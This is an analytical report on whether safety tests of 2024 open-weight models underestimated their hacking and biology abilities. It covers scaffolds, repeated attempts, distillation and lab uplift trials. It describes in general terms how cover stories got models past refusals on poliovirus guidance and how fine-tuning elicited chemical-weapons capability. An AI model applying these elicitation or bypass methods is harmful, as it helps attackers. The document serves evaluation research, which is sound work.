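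None of the four models had open weights. Glazunov and Brand tried Mistral's models but could not get the agent to work reliably through the company's interface. Llama 3 405B outscored GPT-4 Turbo in Meta's later single-prompt test, so it might have gained a lot from such a scaffold, but only if it was also good at using tools.

Meta's scores were therefore far too low for at least two closed models. Its conclusion was more accurate. Bhatt and colleagues had written that models were unlikely to disrupt attack and defence "in their present states". Glazunov and Brand also thought models needed substantial progress before they would matter much to security researchers' daily work.

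### From 40 to 95 percent on InterCode-CTF

Scores on another hacking benchmark, InterCode-CTF, rose almost as steeply. *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which uses 100 capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reached 95 percent in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*.

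| Test | Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, 10 turns | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Google DeepMind, March 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 (reported as 29%) |
| EnIGMA, September 2024 | An agent with interactive tools | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Turtayev and colleagues, December 2024 | GPT-4o, plans by o1-preview, 30 turns, 5 attempts | 81 of 85 (95%) |

These percentages are not directly comparable because Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, mostly ones that needed websites that no longer worked. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved 72 of the other 85 tasks, a rate of 85 percent, and Palisade's lead was 10 points rather than 23. The models differed too, so the history alone can't show how much the scaffolds contributed.

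Palisade's own experiments give a better estimate. With the original 2023 scaffold and one attempt per task, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks, the newer GPT-4o solved only 26, and o1-preview solved 49. With ten attempts, GPT-4 solved 53 and GPT-4o solved 43 (about 51 percent). GPT-4o then reached 83 percent with an improved scaffold that used ReAct, more software tools, a fuller record of earlier steps and a stricter output format. This was a gain of more than 30 points even over its ten-attempt score.

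The researchers then took their best agent and changed one thing at a time.

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| No change | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini acts instead of GPT-4o | 71 |
| No structured output format | 73 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No added software | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| Plans by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |

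No single change accounts for the improvement. Apart from switching to a smaller model, removing the output format caused the largest drop in solved tasks, because the format had helped the agent write valid commands and submit answers correctly. The other features could partly make up for one another, so removing any one of them reduced the number of solved tasks by only 2 to 4. The benchmark was also too easy to separate the best designs, since only four tasks were left unsolved.

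GPT-4o-mini still solved 71 tasks, far more than the stronger o1-preview had solved with the original scaffold. It had more attempts and used o1-preview's plans, so the comparison between the models isn't fair, but it shows that a score from one scaffold can be a poor predictor of a score from another. Turtayev and colleagues got their result in weeks using well-known methods. A more complex design that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better.

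### Had the answers leaked?

Since picoCTF exercises are public, the models might have seen the answers during training. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when a stuck GPT-3.5 agent submitted answers that belonged to other tasks. They told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which they thought could mean that the tasks were simple.

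Leaving out those nine tasks would hardly change the result. Even if the best agent solved all nine, it also solved 72 of the other 76, or about 95 percent. A model might remember how to solve a task without remembering the answer, and this check would not detect that. The researchers concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark.

Leaked answers are a poor explanation for the improvement, however, because GPT-4o had the same training when it solved 26 tasks as when it solved more than 70. A better scaffold may have given it more chances to use memorized answers, but memorization alone did not get it past 26. Leaks are a bigger problem for comparisons between companies' models, and Turtayev and colleagues suggested that leaks might explain why GPT models started out ahead of Gemini.

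### An open model improved for under $36

Palisade tested only OpenAI's closed models. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model that Alibaba released in 2024. They asked how much an attacker could improve it with eight hours on one high-end H100 processor, which they priced at less than $36. The attacker could not use a stronger model or any outside information.

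They divided 90 usable InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for practice and 36 for testing. With an existing scaffold, 20 turns and one attempt, the model solved 58 percent of the test tasks on average. They tried five ways to improve it:

- more attempts
- more turns in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own successful attempts at the practice tasks
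- having the model redesign the scaffold's workflow, keeping the designs that did best in practice

The best result within the budget was at least 81 percent of tasks solved, compared with a baseline of 58 percent, a relative increase of more than 40 percent. The table shows results for several of the methods, calculated from the study's counts of failed tasks.

| Method | Attempts | Share of 36 test tasks solved |
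|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 1 | 48% |
| 20 turns | 1 | 55% |
| 30 turns | 1 | 58% |
| Training on its own successes | 1 | 53% |
| Redesigned workflow | 1 | 63% |
| Repeated attempts | 10 | 81% |
| Repeated attempts with rewritten instructions | 10 | 81% |

(The 20-turn score is 55 percent here instead of 58 because it comes from a slightly different set of runs.)

Most of the gain came from repetition. Wei and colleagues emphasise that rewriting the instructions makes the search more efficient. After five attempts, rewriting scored 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for repetition alone, but after ten attempts the difference was about a third of one task. Each further attempt added less, with the second raising the score by 10 points and the tenth by less than 1.

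The methods that could improve a single attempt helped much less. The redesigned workflow added about 8 points, partly by eliminating formatting errors in the model's commands. Wei and colleagues also report a benefit from training the model on its own successes, but their count of failures on the test tasks shows no improvement. Allowing more turns stopped helping at about 40. In one run, the model got stuck on the fifth turn and repeated itself until it had used all 60.

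So the improved agent was mainly more persistent, not more skilled. That still counts towards the elicitation gap if an attacker can keep trying, and the price was low enough for almost anyone who could set up the software. Wei and colleagues also excluded stronger models, web search and human advice, which a real attacker would probably use.

The same model solved few of the harder exercises. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 tasks from professional competitions. In a typical attempt, Qwen solved 2 of them with 10 turns and 2.5 with 30 turns. On 200 university-level tasks, the same increase in turns raised the average from about 5 to 7. Repeated attempts also improved these scores, but the scores started very low. Even without extra turns or attempts, a test that found Qwen weak at professional-level hacking would have been roughly right.

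### Why automatic checking makes improvement cheap

Wei and colleagues could improve the model without expert help because software can check whether the string submitted in a CTF exercise is correct. An attacker can therefore run a model many times and ignore every failure, without understanding why one attempt worked. The attacker can also use the results to select successful attempts as training examples or to find out which version of a scaffold is better.

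Many real hacking tasks have a similar check, such as whether a program crashes or a stolen password works. Glazunov and Brand made automatic checking one of Naptime's design principles for this reason. Hacking can also bring in money to fund the attempts, since companies reward people who report flaws and criminals extort more than a billion dollars a year with ransomware. Laboratory plans have no such check, so the gains in hacking are weak evidence of how far a scaffold would improve a model's help with biology.

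The benefit depends on whether the attacker can start again. An attacker can reset a program on their own computer after each failure, but a live website usually retains the effects of earlier attempts. Wei and colleagues point out that it may lock an account after several wrong passwords or block the attacker's address.

If the target retains information from earlier attempts, the relevant score is closer to pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. For Qwen, that is the 63 percent from the redesigned workflow, not the 81 percent from ten attempts. An attacker may be able to practise on a copy of the target first, but this uses up the compute budget. Training the model on its own successes took about seven of the eight processor-hours. Practice also helps only if the copy behaves like the real system.

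Early tests should therefore have reported at least two scores, one for a single attempt and one for many. Several testers allowed repeated attempts, but usually a small, fixed number. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has stopped.

### When a scaffold did not help

Two studies of GPT-4 and open models provide the best evidence against blaming early testers for weak scaffolds. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, built 15 practice websites with different flaws. Their agent had a browser, a command line, six public documents on web security and a detailed prompt that encouraged it to try different approaches.

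With five attempts at each of 15 websites, GPT-4 hacked 11, or 73 percent, and GPT-3.5 hacked one. The eight open models, which included Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, hacked none, though their scaffold gave them the same documents and detailed prompt as GPT-4. Without these, GPT-4's success rate fell to 13 percent.

Two months later, much the same team tested the same ten models on 15 known flaws, nearly all in real software (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). They gave each model the public description of the flaw and a simple 91-line agent. With five attempts at each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of them and the open models exploited none.

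Another agent, AutoAttacker, produced a similar result. According to *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), it achieved all 14 objectives with GPT-4 and three with GPT-3.5, but none with Llama 2. In the original InterCode-CTF study, Yang and colleagues could not even get Vicuna-13B or StarChat-16B to issue commands in a consistent format.

Fang and colleagues found that most of the open models used the tools incorrectly and planned badly. One exception was OpenChat 3.5, a small model with 7 billion weights. It used the tools properly and tried the right kind of attack about a quarter of the time, but it could not adapt when the website responded. More attempts or a better tool might not have fixed that.

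These experiments were not equally fair to every model. The researchers chose the prompt that worked best, apparently for GPT-4, and ran the GPT models through OpenAI's own agent interface. The Llama 2 models were chat versions, so refusals may have caused some of their failures. Naptime's results for Gemini 1.5 Flash also show how much a small prompt change can help a weaker model. At least one result suggested that an open model could do better. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) notes that Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0 only marginally outperformed the open-weight Lemur-70B on InterCode-CTF.

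Still, unfair prompts are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 87 percent to zero. Testers who skipped the scaffold probably missed little with most open models from 2023, because those models could not have used it.

That excuse was not valid for long. Fang and colleagues expected open models to become capable of hacking websites with further tuning. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, released later in 2024, solved more than half of its InterCode-CTF tasks with an existing scaffold before anyone tried to improve it. As open models got better at using tools, testing them without a scaffold therefore understated their abilities more. Llama 3.1 came out between the earlier open models and Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. Its failures as an autonomous attacker in Meta's simple command loop could reflect either a weak scaffold or a weak model, and Wan and colleagues did not run the comparison that would show which.

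### From school exercises to real attacks

A score of 95 percent on InterCode-CTF means an agent can solve puzzles written for teenagers. The researchers who assembled the benchmark took an average of three and a half minutes to solve each one. Each puzzle comes with the relevant files, and there is always something to find.

Real attackers have to find a weakness before they can exploit it. Glazunov and Brand describe much of security research as looking in the right places within a large, complicated system and working out what an attacker could control there, but their test programs didn't require either step.

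When Fang and colleagues withheld the descriptions of the 15 known flaws, GPT-4's success rate fell from 87 percent to 7. It correctly identified the flaw in a third of the cases but could exploit only one of them. In the earlier study, they also let their best agent examine about 50 real websites, chosen because they were old and probably neglected. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information.

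*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites CAIBench, a collection of security tests that includes simulated networks, as evidence that success on isolated tasks does not reliably predict success in a complete operation. Repeated attempts also help less when an attack has many stages. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing each of six independent stages, it will complete all six only about 26 percent of the time.

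Individual skills could still be dangerous in models that performed poorly on complete attacks. Later in 2024, Google's team used a successor to Naptime called Big Sleep to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Willison (2024) reports that Big Sleep was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models in the Naptime study, and that the developers fixed the flaw before it reached a release. The model was closed, and it was used by experts who partly looked for variations on previously reported flaws, which gave it a much better starting point than a blank search. Even so, it found a real flaw after scoring only 1 percent on Meta's buffer overflow tasks with a single prompt and no tools.

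## Can later methods improve weights released before 2025?

A test can be accurate on the day a developer releases a model and still be out of date a year later. The weights stay the same, but anyone who kept a copy can apply methods that nobody knew when the testers did their work. In the formula for the elicitation gap, the cost of a method then depends on the year, y:

G(B, y) = max { S(m) : c(m, y) ≤ B } − S(t)

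An attacker cannot use a method that nobody has invented, whatever their budget, and methods usually get cheaper after someone publishes them. The gap therefore tends to grow over time, even if the attacker's budget B stays the same.

Later methods quickly made open models from 2024 more capable. In January 2025, further training raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on a mathematics contest from 26 to 70 percent. There is much less evidence about how these methods affect performance on dangerous tasks. By January 2025, attackers could also download newer models that were more capable than the improved Llama.

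### Measuring improvement in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, saw this problem early. They collected published results on ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it tools, prompting it better, building scaffolds, choosing among several answers and fine-tuning on better data. Because researchers had measured these methods on different tests, Davidson and colleagues converted each gain into a common unit. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing C and then applies the method. If reaching the same score without the method would take an amount C′, then

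compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer was a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much compute, so on those tests learning to use tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, though some methods made each answer 100 times more expensive to produce. Davidson and colleagues concluded that many people who could not afford to build a leading model could afford to improve one. They suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers would take precautions before a model's tested ability reaches the level they consider dangerous.

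The individual figures were rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and many of their estimates were only lower bounds. The gain also varied widely between tests. Cleaner training data combined with majority voting gave a gain of more than 2,000 times on two mathematics tests, but the lower bound on two science tests was only 6 times.

Their general conclusion has held up well. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. It estimated a gain of about 10, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. The benefit was largest in mathematics and programming, and almost absent on about a tenth of the benchmarks. The estimate covers only closed models. It also isn't a fully independent check, because one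 of Davidson's co-authors worked at Epoch AI.

The multipliers are still imprecise. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that a gain can depend on how much computing went into the original training, so a figure from a small model may not apply to a large one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after pre-training were worth a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, a two-year-old test result would be out of date by a factor of 9.

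### Teaching 2024 models to reason

The clearest case came from DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released R1, an open-weight model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used R1 to produce 800,000 examples and trained smaller Llama and Qwen models to imitate them. In this method, called distillation, a "student" model learns from the output of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

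At about the same time, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, showed that a student model might need only 1,000 examples. They collected 59,000 questions with worked answers from a Google reasoning model, selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well presented, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. When the trained model was about to stop early, their software could add the word "Wait" to make it continue.

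The table shows scores before and after, in percent. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems for strong high-school students. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates scored about 70 percent. The earlier Llama scores come from NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), and the earlier Qwen ones from Muennighoff and colleagues.

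| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek, 800,000 examples | 10.0 → 50.4 | 50.4 → 89.1 | 25.3 → 49.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek, 800,000 examples | 25.8 → 70.0 | 73.8 → 94.5 | 50.5 → 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek, 800,000 examples | 26.7 → 72.6 | 84.0 → 94.3 | 49.0 → 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | s1, 1,000 examples | 26.7 → 56.7 | 84.0 → 93.0 | 49.0 → 59.6 |

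The small Llama model went from guessing on the science questions to getting about half of them right. Most of s1's gain came from training. Without the added "Wait", the model still scored 50.0 percent on AIME and 56.6 percent on GPQA. Wu (2025) argues in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that s1's apparent improvement with longer reasoning came largely from cutting its answers short in the comparison runs. This weakens the claim that longer reasoning improved s1's results but doesn't affect the before-and-after scores.

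AIME has only 30 problems, so scores vary a lot by chance. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested DeepSeek's version of Qwen2.5-32B repeatedly, and single runs scored from 60 to 80 percent. The improvements are too large to be explained by chance. Leaked answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the models improved just as clearly on the 2025 contest, which took place after DeepSeek had released the models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 6.7 percent on that contest before the training and 55.0 percent after. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) independently measured 10.7 percent for Alibaba's chat version of a small mathematics model and 39.0 percent for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

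Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about 7 processor-hours, which would cost around $14 at $2 an hour. That excludes the work of generating and choosing the examples. The choice mattered, because 1,000 examples chosen at random gave much worse results.

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek's 8-billion-weight Llama took about 610 processor-hours, or roughly $1,200, including the cost of running the teacher model, R1. The estimate assumes an average of 750 tokens per example, but R1 used nearly 8,800 tokens per problem on a set of competition mathematics, so the true cost may have been several times higher. Only DeepSeek had to pay it, though, because everyone else could download the finished models.

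*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 55.5 percent on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek's distillation, and 69.8 percent after further training by another team. A January test result for the distilled model would also have been out of date within months.

### Repeated attempts with older models

Some of the improvement required no training. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) let open models from 2024 try each problem up to 10,000 times. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in published software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent in one attempt and 56 percent with 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent in one attempt. The 250 attempts cost about $1.80 per problem.

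Brown and colleagues published their findings on the benefit of repeated attempts in July 2024, the month Meta released Llama 3.1. Testers therefore had less excuse for missing that benefit than for failing to foresee R1.

As with hacking exercises, the gain depended on being able to recognise success. The software faults came with automatic tests, which ordinary mathematics problems lack. On such problems, Llama 3 8B produced at least one right answer to 82.9 percent in 100 attempts and to 98.4 percent in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues picked one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model that rated the answers, the extra attempts raised the score only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent at best.

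Very large numbers of attempts can also make a model look better than it is. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27 to 57 percent on the mathematics problems with 10,000 attempts, but many of those successes were probably lucky guesses at a short answer. No Pythia model solved any of the programming contest problems, which require a program that passes a series of tests.

### Did the training reveal an ability or teach one?

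If the original model already solves a problem once in a few hundred attempts, training that makes it succeed every time has mostly revealed an ability it already had. If the original model never solves the problem, the training has probably taught it something new.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning. The trained models did better than the originals with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight original solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read solutions to the hardest problems and found that most of the problems the originals solved had at least one soundly reasoned solution. They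 concluded that reinforcement learning made existing abilities more reliable, while distillation could add new ones.

In DeepSeek's own comparison, large-scale reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-32B to 47.0 percent on AIME 2024, while training it to imitate R1 brought it to 72.6 percent. But imitation can improve a model without teaching it much mathematics. The 1,000 examples used to train s1 could hardly have contained enough mathematics to explain its improvement, and an automatic grader judged only 54 percent of their answers correct. Qwen2.5 could probably do most of the mathematics already, and the training taught it to reason for longer.

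Reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond their original limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes training that adds a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond that limit. This training raised the scores of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, both with one attempt per problem and with 256.

Whether a later method brings out a hidden ability or adds a new one doesn't matter to an attacker, but the distinction is useful to someone deciding whether to release a model. Testers can find a hidden ability on release day by running the model hundreds of times and checking the results automatically, which gives them a rough forecast of what reinforcement learning could later make reliable. They can't test what a future teacher model will add, so they need to allow a margin for it, such as Davidson's safety buffer.

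DeepSeek's examples improved Meta's and Alibaba's models by similar amounts. This is also relevant to marginal risk, because if one company had kept its weights private, an attacker could have improved the other's models instead.

### Do gains in mathematics carry over to dangerous tasks?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, once by having it imitate a larger model and once with reinforcement learning. The table gives scores in percent.

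| Test | Original | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning for software agents | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |

Mathematics training improved answers to difficult science questions, which often require several steps of reasoning, but barely improved answers to the medical questions. Some of the gains may also have come from learning to answer in the right format, because the original base model had not learned to follow instructions. This pattern suggests that later reasoning training would help an attacker more with planning and calculation than with facts or practical laboratory knowledge that the model never learned.

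The evidence that later methods improve hacking is mixed, because a hacking agent needs to use tools as well as reason. In NVIDIA's comparison, DeepSeek's distillation lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of calling software functions from 44.3 to 37.8 percent, but raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 60.4 to 65.5 percent. Both models became worse at following instructions. In the earlier study of Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, more attempts helped with hacking exercises, but training the model on its own successes did not.

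*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin et al., 2026) found that further training closed about 39 percent of the gap on chemical-weapons tasks between Llama 3.3 70B and a stronger model.

### Why gpt-oss may be a poor guide to older models

These improvements are far larger than the few points that OpenAI's specialised training added to gpt-oss. A likely reason is that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had received far less reinforcement learning before release.

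DeepSeek's results show that reasoning training helps less as a model receives more of it. R1 and the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 share a base model. V3 scored 39.2 percent on AIME 2024 and 59.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, while R1 scored 79.8 and 71.5. These gaps may understate the effect of reasoning training, because V3 had already learned partly from an earlier version of R1, according to Epoch AI. R1's final round of reinforcement learning raised its AIME score by less than 2 points, which DeepSeek attributed to the large amount of reasoning training in earlier rounds.

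Imitation also helped Qwen2.5 more than gpt-oss. Training on 1,000 examples raised Qwen2.5's AIME score by 23 points, without the added "Wait", while learning from a stronger model's successful attempts raised gpt-oss's hacking scores by no more than 4 points. The tasks were different, so the models' starting points may not explain the whole gap.

The gpt-oss study is therefore weak evidence that Meta lost little by not training Llama 3.1 for its tests. It is better evidence about models that have already had extensive reasoning training. Even so, a large gain in reasoning would not necessarily have made Llama 3.1 much more dangerous in biology, since gpt-oss reasoned well and still did badly on laboratory protocols.

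### Would an attacker simply download a newer model?

An attacker with access to better open models has little reason to improve an old one. If newer models always overtake improved older ones, any underestimate in an old test soon stops mattering. The dates and scores mostly support this argument.

| Open-weight model | Released | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 25.8% | 50.5% |
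| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 39.2% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled from R1 | January 2025 | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 79.5% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 91.4% | 81.0% |

The improved Llama was behind from the day it appeared, because anyone could also download R1, the better model used to train it. Attackers could not use R1 to train Llama until January 2025, when they could also start using R1 itself. The January release therefore made old models much better but gave attackers less reason to use them. By May, the updated R1 in Wani and colleagues' comparison scored 21 points higher than the improved Llama in mathematics and 16 points higher in science.

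R1 is a very large model, and NVIDIA ran it on a server with eight high-end processors. Someone with less equipment might have preferred a smaller distilled model. The distilled models' advantage for such users lasted about two months in mathematics, until Alibaba released QwQ-32B. It lasted longer in science, where NVIDIA measured QwQ-32B at 58.8 percent on GPQA, below the 62.1 percent DeepSeek reported for its distilled Qwen model of the same size.

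At least one older model became a leading open model after later improvements. NVIDIA compressed Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had tested for its July 2024 release, and trained it further on R1's output and with reinforcement learning. In April 2025, nine months after Meta's release, the testing company Artificial Analysis rated the result the most intelligent open model. The reinforcement learning for reasoning alone took about 140,000 processor-hours, or roughly $280,000 at $2 an hour. That is more than a lone hobbyist would likely spend but well below the million-dollar budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker.

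R1 is an example of new training applied to old weights, since DeepSeek built it on the base model it had published with V3 a month earlier. Someone who had tested V3 in December and judged it safe could not have dismissed the elicitation gap by calling R1 a newer model, because much of R1's advantage came from capability that the test of V3 had missed.

The argument that newer models make older ones less of a concern is strongest for judging how dangerous an old model is today. By mid-2025, few attackers would have gained much by retraining Llama 3.1. But the argument doesn't make the original scores accurate, and it doesn't apply to the months before a better model appeared. It also assumes that someone has measured the newer models properly, which OpenAI's light testing of gpt-oss's rivals gives reason to doubt.

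## What have later biology tests found?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether stronger models help novices with biology tasks. The models gave at most modest help in a laboratory, which fits the early finding of little or no uplift, but they helped a great deal on computer-based tasks. None of these researchers compared using an altered open-weight model from 2024 with using the internet alone, so we can only infer what their results imply about such models.

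### RAND's challenge to the early assessments

RAND published one of the early null results and later one of the most direct criticisms of them. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024, could already guide a motivated user in developing a biological weapon. Meta had released the Llama model after judging the risk to be low. In a version from June 2025, Brent and McKelvey wrote that existing assessments "underestimate this risk" because they rely on poor benchmarks and a mistaken belief about tacit knowledge.

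Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people gain from experience and find hard to put into words, such as how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy. If making a weapon depends on it, a chatbot that can only describe the work is not very dangerous. Brent and McKelvey reply that tacit knowledge is a collection of separate abilities, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures. They argue that a language model can put each of these into words, so the knowledge is no longer tacit.

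Brent and McKelvey's main historical example in the RAND paper is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about the paper, says that Breivik had no real scientific training and learned the chemistry largely from the internet, solving unexpected problems as he went. Brent and McKelvey argue that his work was more complex than the lab work needed to handle animal viruses.

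They then asked the three models about producing live poliovirus and judged the guidance accurate. They also found that a plausible cover story could get the models to help. So even the released version of Llama 3.1, with its refusals intact, could apparently provide such guidance.

The Breivik case is weaker evidence than it looks. Breivik succeeded without AI, so if his case shows that determined amateurs can teach themselves difficult techniques, it also suggests that they need a chatbot less. One success is also little help in estimating how often such attempts succeed, because people who fail seldom leave a detailed record.

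Brent and McKelvey held the conversations with the models themselves, so they tested what information the models could provide, but not whether a novice would ask the right questions or understand the answers. They also reviewed past efforts to document how to construct pathogens, which suggests that some of this guidance was already available in writing. To show that Llama 3.1 increased the risk, they would have needed to compare people who used it with people who had only the written sources.

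Their argument about tacit knowledge also assumes too readily that someone who has been told how to do something can do it. A novice may understand an accurate instruction and still carry it out badly. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

### Novices in a laboratory

Two small pilots gave some support to the view that laboratory skill is less of a barrier than many people assume. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude improved performance, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without it.

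In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 finished on their first attempt, as did one of the five with only the internet. If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in favour of the o1 group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the o1 users had finished. The total for the internet group is unclear, because the paper describes one more success, which would make two, but reports three. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups.

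*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which followed in the summer of 2025. The researchers, most of them from the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

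Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The instructions stated only the goals, so participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

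The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, which filter questions and answers. Hong and colleagues do not describe the models as helpful-only, so they may still have been trained to refuse some requests. Any refusal training probably mattered little because the tasks were harmless.

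The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76).

Most of the other results favoured AI:

- The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it (p = 0.059).
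- Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures for growing cells were 80 and 63 percent, a statistically significant difference. The researchers did not adjust for having tested several tasks.
- People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.
- When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

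Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85 percent probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

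### How much could the laboratory trial have missed?

The trial was large for its kind, but only nine people completed the core tasks. When planning it, the researchers expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from about 6.6 to 12.4 percent.

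Even a modest improvement in each task could produce a rise of that size. Suppose a novice has a 40 percent chance of completing each of the three core tasks, and the tasks are independent. The chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. If AI raised the chance for each task to 50 percent, the chance of completing all three would be 12.5 percent, almost twice as high, and the trial would probably not have detected the increase. So the main result rules out the very large effect that some people feared, but not a doubling.

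The trial also left out some of what a real attacker would have to do, which made the work easier for both groups. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could work on the tasks only during the sessions, and they were not given specialised software built around the models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that the models could enable.

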